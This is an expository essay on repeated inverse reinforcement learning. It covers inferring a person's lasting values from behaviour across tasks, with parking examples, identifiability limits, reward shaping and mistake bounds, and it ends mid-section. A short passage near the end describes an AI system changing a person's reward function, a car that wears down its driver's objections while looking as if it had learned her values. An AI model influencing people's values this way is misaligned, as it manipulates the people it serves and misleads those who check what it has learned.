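# Using variation across tasks to separate lasting values from task-specific goals

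## Lasting values, task goals and why one task cannot separate them

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer what people value from what they do. This is difficult because behaviour reflects both what people care about in general and what the task at hand calls for. Over a year, a driver might park outside her office, at a hospital and on a narrow street near a friend's house. She wants something different from the parking space each time, such as a short walk, a quick exit or a cheap meter, but she never boxes in a neighbouring car. An observer would naturally conclude that she cares about not boxing people in, and that she would act the same way in a car park where nobody has yet watched her. Does comparing her behaviour across many tasks justify that conclusion, and what else must the observer assume to reach it?

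A *lasting value* is a part of what an agent pursues or avoids that stays the same across a stated range of tasks. A *task goal* is something the agent pursues only because of the task at hand. A value that lasts across one range may not last across a wider one. For example, a driver who is considerate on every city street may be inconsiderate in a muddy field at a festival. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a working day. Getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues each have their own goal, but the same person cares about health, money and staying within moral and legal bounds during all of them.

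### Three things that could stay fixed

The driver's clean record has at least three explanations. She may value an outcome, namely neighbours who can get out, and weigh it against her own convenience. She may respect a constraint, a limit that holds whatever her task goal is. Or she may have a habit: an instructor once taught her to stop a metre short of the next car, and she has done it ever since without a thought for anybody. (An instrumental goal, which she would pursue only because it helps with something else, such as avoiding quarrels, can look just as steady.)

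On an ordinary day, an outcome the driver weighs, a constraint and a habit all look alike, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Raising the stakes separates an outcome she weighs from a constraint. If she is late for a birth and the only quick space traps another car, she may take it if she is weighing outcomes, but not if she is following a constraint. Changing the means separates both from a habit. If leaving a one-metre gap would push her bonnet across someone's exit, a driver who wants her neighbours to get out will close the gap, while a driver acting from habit will leave the metre and block the exit.

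Philosophers of desire use a similar test. On the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the standard objection that a woman with a stutter would then count as desiring to stutter. The usual repair is to require a disposition to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring the thing about. A tic doesn't meet this requirement, but a driver who parks flexibly does. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense, as a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. This distinction is much harder to detect from behaviour alone than the one between a tic and a desire.

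Psychologists usually define values as goals that stay constant across situations. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines them as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance" that serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Security and independence qualify, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples, since both may matter at work, in school, in sport, in business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. The definition leaves open whether any given person has goals that carry over from one situation to the next, and which ones.

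Two further points in Schwartz's account complicate the inference. He suggests that narrower goals, which other psychologists call "personal projects" or "life tasks", may be expressions of values in particular domains of life. If so, some of what looks like a task goal is a lasting value, and an observer who subtracts the task goal will also subtract part of the value. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) adds that a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, and that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Stable values can therefore produce uneven behaviour, as when the driver's concern for neighbours does not show in an empty car park.

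Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from *standing* desires, which the person has even while they play none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Nora wants tea now, thinks about it and puts the kettle on, whereas Ben wants new skates for two or three months but doesn't think about them for most of that time. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that the rest are dispositions to form them. Others reply that standing desires help explain people's reactions. A new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to know what tea is available to her, and it delights her because she already wanted to try new kinds. Either view is adequate for inferring values from behaviour, since a disposition that reliably produces the desire predicts the same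 choices. But a standing desire need not be a lasting value. Ben's standing desire for skates ends when he buys them, which makes it a rather good example of a task goal.

Schwartz asked people to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). By 1993, his survey had covered 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. The methods in machine learning instead assume that people cannot state their values directly. Amin and colleagues suppose that a person can only show what she would do, or judge what someone else did.

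### Behaviour as the pursuit of θ + R

To make the inference exact, researchers describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, which are the possible situations (where the car is, which spaces are free), and a set of *actions* the agent can take in each state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and researchers assume the agent maximises the total over time.

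Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The *value* of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum

V(s) = E[Y₁ + γY₂ + γ²Y₃ + …],

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the rewards that arrive at successive steps when the agent follows π. An optimal policy makes this as large as possible from every state.

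Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relates it to the economists' notion of revealed preference and distinguishes two uses of IRL. If the aim is to copy a skill, a wrong reward function is acceptable as long as the copy works, but if the aim is to learn what the *demonstrator* (the agent under observation) actually wants, the reward function itself must be right.

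Ordinary IRL looks for a single reward function. Amin and colleagues split it in two:

Y = θ + R.

Here θ is the lasting value, which is the same in every task, and R is the task goal. In the example of a self-driving car, R rewards a successful parallel park, and θ holds the principles of good driving that are hard to write down in full, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The demonstrator behaves optimally for the sum of θ and R. The observer knows R, the states and the dynamics, so only θ is unknown.

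This additive model fits one of the three explanations for the driver's record better than the others. Because it adds R and θ, a large enough R in favour of a bad space will outweigh any finite θ against it. Amin and colleagues also keep each entry of θ between −1 and 1 and put no such cap on R, so their set-up cannot represent a true constraint exactly. It can only imitate one with a penalty larger than anything the tasks at hand could offset. It cannot represent a habit at all, because a habit is a regularity in the policy that does not come from a reward.

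### A parking example

Suppose the driver reaches a street with two free spaces. Parking in the tight space by the door would box in a neighbour, while parking in the roomy one further away would trouble nobody. The task goal is convenience, with R = 5 for the tight space and R = 4 for the roomy one. Let θ be 0 for the roomy space and unknown for the tight one. The rewards arrive at the same time, so discounting does not affect her choice. She takes the roomy space.

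She will do that whenever 5 + θ is less than 4, so her choice shows only that θ is below −1. She then goes to a second street, where the roomy space is even further away and worth only 3.

| θ for boxing in a neighbour | First street (tight 5 + θ, roomy 4) | Second street (tight 5 + θ, roomy 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.5 against 4: tight | 4.5 against 3: tight |
| −1.5 | 3.5 against 4: roomy | 3.5 against 3: tight |
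| −3 | 2 against 4: roomy | 2 against 3: roomy |
| −100 | −95 against 4: roomy | −95 against 3: roomy |

On the first street, drivers with θ = −1.5 and θ = −3 make the same choice. The first is mildly considerate and the second is twice as considerate, but no number of observations on that street will tell them apart. They choose differently on the second street, where drivers with θ = −3 and θ = −100 still choose alike. The driver in the last row behaves as if she were under a constraint, and only a task with more at stake would show whether she is.

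The driver's motive is uncertain, as well as the size of θ. She may not care about her neighbours at all, and may dislike parking close to other cars because she worries about her paintwork. On both streets, the space that boxes someone in is also the one close to another car, so either motive gives the same figures in the table. More streets like these would not help to distinguish the two motives. A second task helps only if one feature occurs without the other, as in a narrow bay beside a car that can still drive straight out.

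Some of the uncertainty about θ does not affect behaviour. Adding 10 to θ for every state raises each total by 10 on any streets, so no choice changes. Amin and colleagues prove that when rewards attach to states, two versions of θ lead to the same optimal policies in all possible tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. They remove the constant by fixing θ at zero for a reference state. In IRL generally, multiplying the whole reward function by any positive number also leaves behaviour unchanged. In the additive model, θ cannot be rescaled this way, because R is known and sets the unit of measurement. A θ of −3 means that the driver would give up at most 3 units of convenience to avoid that state.

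θ is *identifiable* when the data fix it up to differences that could never affect behaviour. By that standard one street leaves it wide open.

### Rewards that explain too much

The parking example understates the problem because it lets only one number vary. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The set always includes the absurd case in which the total reward is zero everywhere, so every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions "just silly", but nothing in the data excludes them. In the additive model, the absurd solution is θ = −R, which describes a driver whose values exactly cancel the attractions of the errand and who is therefore indifferent between all the parking spaces in town.

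Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among all the reward functions that fit, the one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this requires a cap on the size of the reward, because otherwise the separation could grow without limit. An optional penalty favours reward functions with few non-zero entries. The result is a linear programme that a computer solves quickly. The method is a sensible way to get an answer, but a poor way to learn how much someone cares. If we cap the total reward at 10 in either direction and leave out the penalty, the method assigns +10 to the roomy space and −10 to the tight one, whether the driver is mildly considerate or scrupulous.

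A less obvious family of rival explanations comes from work on training. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning system towards a distant goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle received a bonus for riding towards its target and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen illustrates the fault with a simple example in which every move has a reward of −1 and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, which the bicycle can collect forever.

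Ng, Harada and Russell found the cure in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and for a move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example (where γ = 1), let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. The bonus is then +3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back, so the two steps together still give a total reward of −2. Along any path, the terms +γΦ and −Φ for each intermediate state cancel once discounting is applied, leaving −Φ of the starting state. Every policy loses that same amount, so their ranking and the optimal policies stay the same. The three authors also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, may alter the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation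 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

This lets an engineer add rewards that help an agent, but it makes an observer's task harder, because each choice of Φ gives another reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, let Φ(s) be the best total reward the agent can achieve from s. The shaped reward for the best action in any state then averages exactly zero, and a worse action brings an immediate average penalty equal to the reward it would lose in the long run. So a driver who wants to get home and plans her route accordingly behaves like a driver who doesn't care about getting home but mildly dislikes each wrong turn.

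The formula for F refers to the state the agent reaches, so the cancellation survives a change of dynamics. But an observer who has watched only one town may record something cruder, such as "left at the church, 0; right at the church, −4". Those numbers depend on the layout of the roads. If the bridge to the left closes, a driver who wants to get home turns right, but the recorded reward still favours left. A wrong reward can therefore work perfectly in the task it came from and fail in the next one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function.

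### Values traded against irrationality

So far we have assumed that the driver is good at getting what she wants. People often are not, and an observer who allows for this must also infer how a person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p. Here R is everything the person wants, lasting or not. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

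Any reward function can be paired with a planner that yields the policy π, because the planner could be one that produces π no matter what reward it receives. More specific pairs also fit the considerate driver's behavior.

- She values what her choices achieve, and chooses perfectly.
- She values the exact opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. She longs to box people in and picks the worst available means every time.
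- She values nothing, and her planner simply outputs these movements.

The last of these is the habit from the start of the section, now in formal dress.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second and third stories, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A very short program (apply p to R) turns any pair that fits into the policy π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The contrived pairs need little more than π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to this minimum. The reversed pair differs from the original by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is almost exactly as simple.

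Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with some supporting arguments, that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the contrived ones, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question. The point about minus signs does not rely on the conjecture and depends little on the language. It shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their negation, which is a serious problem by itself.

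Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a non-mathematical version of the argument. A machine presses button 0 until somebody presses a switch, then presses button 1 until somebody presses the switch again. The machine may want button 0 pressed, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case the switch releases it from an irksome obligation. Or the switch may change what the machine wants. All three readings fit, even though the machine's full program is known.

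When the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary evidence defeats it. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he took to rule out the theory that he wants the reverse of what he does. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that there are a great many of them, and that adding enough assumptions to single out the right one more or less amounts to writing it in by hand. Both have a point. The sandwich refutes the reversed theory only for someone who already believes that people mostly do what serves their ends. Nearly everyone holds that belief, and it removes the worst candidates. But it does not come from observing his choice, and it is too vague to determine how much of a given choice reflects values and how much reflects error.

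Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing an agent in many tasks will not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. If the description of the state includes the name of the street, a hundred parking tasks become one large task with one large policy, and the one-line proof applies again. They propose adding *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct, and these assumptions cannot come from observation.

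In practice, IRL researchers assume that the demonstrator is either optimal or *noisily* rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose better actions and her mistakes are random. Real mistakes, however, are often systematic. Skalse argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, and that the useful question is how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. In the driver example, inferring that θ is below −1 from her choice of the roomy space depends on assuming that she chose optimally. If she didn't notice the tight space, her choice puts no limit on θ.

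## Finding the lasting part when each task's goal is known

In the parking example, a second street narrowed the range of θ because convenience was worth a different amount there and the observer knew how much. Amin and colleagues built a general method, *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, on this idea. The observer faces a series of tasks alongside the same person and tries to work out what she would do in each.

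A task in their model is a pair (E, R). The environment E consists of the states, the actions, the dynamics, the discount factor and the probability of starting in each state, while R is the task's own reward for each state. The states, actions and discount factor are the same in every task, but the starting probabilities, the dynamics and R may change. As before, the demonstrator acts optimally for θ + R, and the observer knows everything except θ, which is a list with one number per state. The tasks must therefore share the same states. If "boxing in a neighbour" were a different state on each street, what the observer learned about it on one street would not apply to the next.

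The observer needs to know only the driver's *state occupancy*, the share of her (discounted) time she spends in each state, so a demonstration doesn't have to show what she would do in states she never reaches. If she spends 70% of her time in a state worth 1 and 30% in a state worth −2, her policy is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 per step. In general, a policy with occupancy x is worth (θ + R)·x, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. All the methods below use this formula to turn each observed choice into a simple inequality about θ.

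### What the full range of tasks could settle

As noted in the previous section, all possible tasks together would determine θ up to an added constant. The proof shows how knowing R helps.

If two possible accounts of the driver's lasting values, θ and θ′, differ by more than a constant, some task would distinguish them. One such task has R = −θ′. A driver whose lasting values are θ′ then gets a total reward of zero in every state and is indifferent between all policies. A driver whose lasting values are θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some other state i. If both drivers start in i and can either stay there for good or move to j for good, the first has no preference and the second moves.

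A known R fixes the scale of θ for the same reason, since θ and 2θ are also rivals that differ by more than a constant. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a similar problem with no task reward, so they try to learn only the direction of the hidden values, not their size.

### When the observer chooses the tasks

The proof shows that a separating task exists, but the observer still has to find it. This is easy if the observer can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues use a single artificial environment. In each state, the demonstrator can either stay forever or move permanently to a reference state where θ and R are both zero. She stays if θ + R is positive for her current state and leaves if it is negative. Her choice therefore reveals whether that state's θ is above or below −R, and the observer can pick each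 new R to halve the range of values θ could still have.

For example, the driver might have a mild liking of θ = 0.3 for one state, a parking space in the shade. At first, the observer knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1.

| R for the shaded space | θ + R (hidden from the observer) | Driver's choice | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
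| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After n demonstrations the range has width 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/2ⁿ. Four demonstrations are enough to get within 0.1, and ten to get within 0.001. Getting within ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, meaning that the number grows no faster than a multiple of log(1/ε).

This bound does not depend on the number of states, because the observer can set R separately for every state and one demonstration covers them all, so the searches run in parallel. Counting demonstrations therefore understates how much data the method uses, since ten demonstrations in a world of a thousand states contain ten thousand separate choices. The observer also needs a great deal of control over the environment. A researcher with a simulator can offer any reward for any state and remove all the exits but one. Nobody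 can do that to a driver in a real city, especially to test the values that matter most, because it would mean offering her more and more money to trap people until she agreed.

### When the tasks arrive from outside

Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that the observer does not choose, and they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In each task the observer proposes a policy. If its value by the demonstrator's own standard is within ε of the best policy's, she accepts it and shows nothing. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done.

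Let d be the number of unknown entries in θ, which is the number of states apart from the reference state. (If rewards depend only on a few features of a state, such as whether it blocks someone, d is the number of those features.) Each candidate θ is a point in d-dimensional space. The observer keeps track of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the true θ.

1. Start with the smallest ball that contains every θ with entries between −1 and 1. Its radius is √d.
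2. When a task arrives, take the centre c of the current region as the best guess, and propose the policy that is optimal for c + R.
3. If the demonstrator accepts the policy, change nothing.
4. If she rejects it, compare her occupancy x\* with the proposed one, x. By her values x\* is better by more than ε, so (θ + R)·(x\* − x) > ε. By the observer's guess x was at least as good, so (c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves (θ − c)·(x\* − x) > ε.
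5. This inequality places θ on one side of a flat cut through the centre. Discard the other half, enclose the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that holds it, and return to step 2.

Each mistake multiplies the volume of the region by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot shrink forever, because the cuts never remove any point within ε/2 of the true θ in every entry, so the region always contains a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the starting volume with this minimum gives the limit. The observer makes at most

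2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks arrive and whoever picks them. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065.

This is a large number for ten unknowns, and much of it comes from step 5, because an ellipsoid around half an ellipsoid is nearly as big as the original. With d = 10, each mistake is guaranteed to remove only about 4% of the volume, so halving it may take 16 mistakes. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016) explains that any ellipsoid method needs on the order of d steps to remove a fixed fraction of the volume, and gives a more efficient method for a related problem.

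No method can avoid the dependence on d. An adversary can offer a choice between an option worth nothing and an option worth θ + R for one state, setting R so that, given what the observer has learned, the total is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any observer will then be wrong about half the time. After going through all d states this way, the adversary moves each R to the middle of the new, narrower range and starts again. Amin and colleagues use this strategy to prove that the worst case involves at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, written Ω(d log(1/ε)). For ten dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, this proof gives a lower bound of about 5 mistakes on average, far below 1,065. The bound in the previous setting is better because an observer who designs the tasks learns about every state at once, while the adversary here allows the observer to learn about only one state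 at a time.

Real drivers demonstrate single journeys rather than whole policies, so the paper includes a version for journeys. The demonstrator objects to a particular action and then takes over from the state where it happened, because if she started again from the beginning, she might never reach that state. The outcome of a single journey depends partly on luck, so the observer collects a batch of corrections before making each cut. In this version, the limit on mistakes rises much faster as the tolerance gets finer. A tolerance ten times finer adds about 507 mistakes to the limit for whole policies when d = 10, but multiplies the limit for journeys by roughly a hundred.

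### Predicting the driver without knowing her values

A limit on mistakes guarantees good predictions in the long run, but the observer may still not know θ. Suppose the driver faces the first street of the parking example every day, with the same R. After one demonstration the observer can copy her and never be wrong again, yet every θ below −1 for boxing in a neighbour remains possible. The limit also restricts only how many mistakes the observer makes, not when they happen. An observer might make forty mistakes in the first month, none for ten years and another when the driver first parks on a ferry. A long run of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence about θ if the tasks were similar.

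Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could produce another mistake, the observer knows the driver's values, θ, to within ε in every entry. If the guess c were off by more than ε for some state, an adversary could set R = −c, which would make every option look worthless to the observer. The observer would then have no reason to prefer that state to nothing, or nothing to that state, though the difference to the driver would be more than ε. But the result requires that the observer could not make a mistake in any possible task, including those nobody will ever set, and the observer can't check that from the tasks that happen to arrive.

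Mathematicians have recently made rapid progress on the prediction half of the problem, which they study as *online inverse linear optimisation*. A learner repeatedly recommends one option from a changing menu, then sees which one an expert with fixed hidden values picks. The learner's total loss is how much worse its recommendations are than the expert's picks, judged by the expert's values and summed over all rounds. It includes the small losses that repeated IRL ignores. For years the best practical limits on this total grew with the number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave an efficient method whose total loss stays below a fixed multiple of d however many rounds are played, with a proof that an AI system found from a single prompt. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh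 and colleagues, 2026) reduced this limit to less than 13√d when the hidden values form a vector of length at most 1. In the worst case, every learner must lose at least √d on average, so only the constant can still be improved.

These models have no task reward, but a known R would cancel out of their proofs as it does in step 4 above. The results therefore also apply to repeated IRL, where the vector θ can have length up to √d and the limit on total loss becomes 12.75d. For ten dimensions, the driver's total loss over all tasks is at most about 128. At most 1,275 tasks can have a loss above 0.1, which is slightly worse than the ellipsoid method's limit of 1,065, and for smaller tolerances the ellipsoid method's limit is far better. However, the newer methods rule out a loss of just under ε on every task forever, which the ellipsoid method allows.

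Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves a limit on how many times the learner's recommendation differs at all from the expert's choice. This limit also doesn't depend on the number of rounds. It requires a margin, meaning that under some set of values the expert's choice always beats the alternatives by at least a fixed amount. This condition holds automatically in many problems where the options are whole-number quantities.

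None of this helps the observer identify θ itself. Cai and colleagues point out that their learner does about as well as the expert without identifying her values.

#### What the spread condition adds

An observer who cannot design every task may still be able to vary R in a fixed environment. A city council that can change parking charges but not the streets is in roughly this position. Whether the observer can find θ then depends on how much the available options differ.

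Amin and colleagues measure this with a number they call the *spread*. Describe each option by its list of features, and subtract the average list from each. The spread is the smallest singular value of the resulting table, which measures how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is zero, some part of θ affects all the options equally and no choice of R will reveal it. If it is positive, a suitable series of task rewards (on the order of d² log(d/ε) of them) brings every entry of the estimate to within

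ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the truth, where K is the number of options. The proof also lets the observer's ties break in whichever way exposes an error.

In the earlier puzzle about the driver's motive, she may care about boxing people in or about parking close to other cars, so each space gets a score for both features. The tight space scores (½, ½) and the roomy one (0, 0). With only these two spaces, the spread is zero, and the observer can learn the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between the two features. The narrow bay beside a car that can still drive straight out scores (0, ½). Adding it raises the spread to about 0.29, and the formula then puts each weight within about 3.5ε of its true value. If two features nearly always occur together, the spread is positive but small, so the guarantee is weak.

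### If the observer is wrong about R

The guarantees above assume that the observer knows exactly what the task is worth to the demonstrator. Suppose the driver cares only half as much about each task reward as the observer believes. She stays in the shaded space whenever 0.3 + R/2 is positive, which is whenever R is above −0.6. The binary search then settles on θ = 0.6, twice the true value. No observation reveals the error, because 0.6 + R is double 0.3 + R/2 and so always has the same sign, which means the observer still predicts all her choices correctly. R therefore fixes the scale of θ only as accurately as the observer knows R.

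An R that leaves something out is more harmful. If the driver is also trying to impress a passenger and R doesn't include this, the observer will attribute the resulting behaviour to θ. If the passenger is there on every observed trip, the observer mistakes a task goal for a lasting value, and the prediction fails on the driver's first trip alone.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the true reward, rather than assuming it is correct, because the designer wrote it with certain situations in mind. The method infers a range of possible true rewards that would have led the designer to write it. In a new environment, a robot can then sensibly avoid states where these possible rewards differ. However, the method does not divide the true reward into a lasting part and a task part.

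### Whether the two parts simply add up

For a single task, the formula Y = θ + R assumes nothing about psychology, because any reward equals the stated one plus whatever is missing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes this when it writes the true reward as a stated reward plus a correction g, which it learns from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Repeated IRL adds the assumption that the missing part is the same in every task.

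That assumption fails if the weight of a value depends on the task. An ambulance driver may care a lot about blocking her neighbours on her day off, but very little when she has a patient on board. No single θ would then fit all her choices. In the ellipsoid algorithm, one misleading cut can permanently discard the right answer.

One remedy is to let the weights vary according to a fixed rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) describe each task by a list of known facts, its *context*, and look for a table W that converts any context into a reward. Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, where a patient's age and weight affect what a doctor should aim for. The lasting part is W, which captures how the doctor's aims depend on the patient. The ellipsoid algorithm still works, but it must now find a number for every pairing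 of a context fact with a feature of the state. With three context facts and ten features, there are 30 unknowns instead of ten. The limit on mistakes grows with the square of the number of unknowns, so it rises roughly ninefold.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The binary search assumes that the driver never makes a mistake. Suppose she makes just one, at R = −0.25, by leaving the shaded space when staying was better by 0.05. The observer concludes that θ is below 0.25, every later answer pushes the estimate up towards 0.25, and it ends 0.05 too low. A mistake on the first question, where staying was better by 0.3, would leave the estimate 0.3 too low. The final error equals the reward per step she lost by making the mistake. People who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake therefore mislead the observer only slightly, whereas someone who regularly overlooks a good option can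 mislead the observer badly.

Several of the newer prediction methods tolerate imperfect experts:

- Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove a limit whose extra term grows only with the square root of the expert's total shortfall, so an expert who is four times as bad adds about twice as much.
- Oki and Sakaue allow up to C wrong choices, without knowing C, in problems such as picking a fixed number of items from a list. Each choice implies that some items rank above others. If the rankings ever run in a circle, at least one choice was wrong, and the algorithm starts afresh.
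- Cai and colleagues need only that the expert's choice is at least as good, by her own standard, as what the learner recommended.

These results are reassuring about the quality of the recommendations, but the evidence about the values themselves is less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slight error in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They analyse inference from a policy in one environment, with no known R to calibrate against, so repeated IRL may be less fragile.

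People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering a taste for thrillers. An observer who knows only that her average loss shrinks towards zero can easily predict her best choice, since copying her latest action is nearly enough. But the paper proves that no algorithm can reliably recover her reward function from the same knowledge, because someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

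The result changes if her choices stay random in a particular way, with the probability of each option rising exponentially with how good she believes it to be. If the strength of the randomness is known and set to 1, someone who picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% values thrillers more by 1 unit. As her beliefs improve, the observer can recover her rewards from such frequencies. Her lapses give the observer information that perfect choices would not, but only if the observer has the right model of how she lapses.

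### Values that change

Repeated IRL also assumes that θ stays fixed across all tasks. Belogolovsky and colleagues allow the expert's values to differ very slightly from one demonstration to the next. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, each entry may move by about 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. That covers small differences between doctors on the same ward, but not a substantial change in an expert's values.

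Larger changes in θ require assuming some other regularity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers rewards that vary over time by assuming either that they switch only rarely or that they are always built from the same few features. An observer who assumes rare switches can treat θ as constant between them, but each period between switches then has to contain enough varied tasks of its own.

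The observer may also cause the person's values to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models how an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function, and shows that existing training methods may reward the system for questionable influence. Repeated IRL is vulnerable to this problem because the observer acts on the person's behalf between demonstrations. If a car parks an inch from its neighbours for years, its driver may stop objecting. The count of mistakes would then fall, just as if the car had learned her original values.

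## Finding the lasting part when task goals are unknown

The methods in the previous section worked because the observer knew R. Someone who watches a driver run errands usually has to guess at it, and then simple arithmetic gets in the way. Suppose the observer has somehow learned the driver's total reward Y on three errands. Compared with parking harmlessly, boxing in a neighbour is worth −2 to her on the first errand, −1 on the second and −3 on the third. Every account in this table fits:

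| Account of the driver | θ | R, errand 1 | R, errand 2 | R, errand 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate, sometimes in a hurry | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No lasting concern for neighbours | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Scrupulous, under enormous pressure | −10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

For any c whatever,

(θ + c) + (Rᵢ − c) = θ + Rᵢ,

so moving c out of every task goal and into the lasting value changes nothing she does. More errands don't help, since each brings its own unknown R. The comparison settles only how the task goals differ from one another (boxing in is worth 1 more on the second errand than on the first, whichever row is true), and that is the part the observer wanted to discard.

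The observer therefore has to assume something about the task goals. One option is to assume that the reward stays fixed while the demonstrator acts under several sets of dynamics. This helps the observer infer Y from behaviour. Y was assumed to be known in the table, but because of reward shaping, behaviour under one set of dynamics doesn't determine it. Another option is to let the goals vary but assume they are drawn from a common distribution centred on θ, which helps the observer infer θ and R from Y.

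### One reward, two towns

In the first town, the driver at the church can turn left toward home or right toward the market, and she turns left 98% of the time. Most of the results below assume the exponential randomness from the previous section, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^(Q/λ). Here Q is the total reward she can expect after taking the action, and λ, which the observer knows, measures how erratic she is. If λ = 1, turning left 98% of the time means that left is worth about 4 more to her than right.

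That 4 could come from the turn itself, the place it leads to, or both. In a second town, the roads behind the church are the other way round.

| Gain from turning left rather than right | Gain from home rather than market | Left turns, first town | Left turns, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

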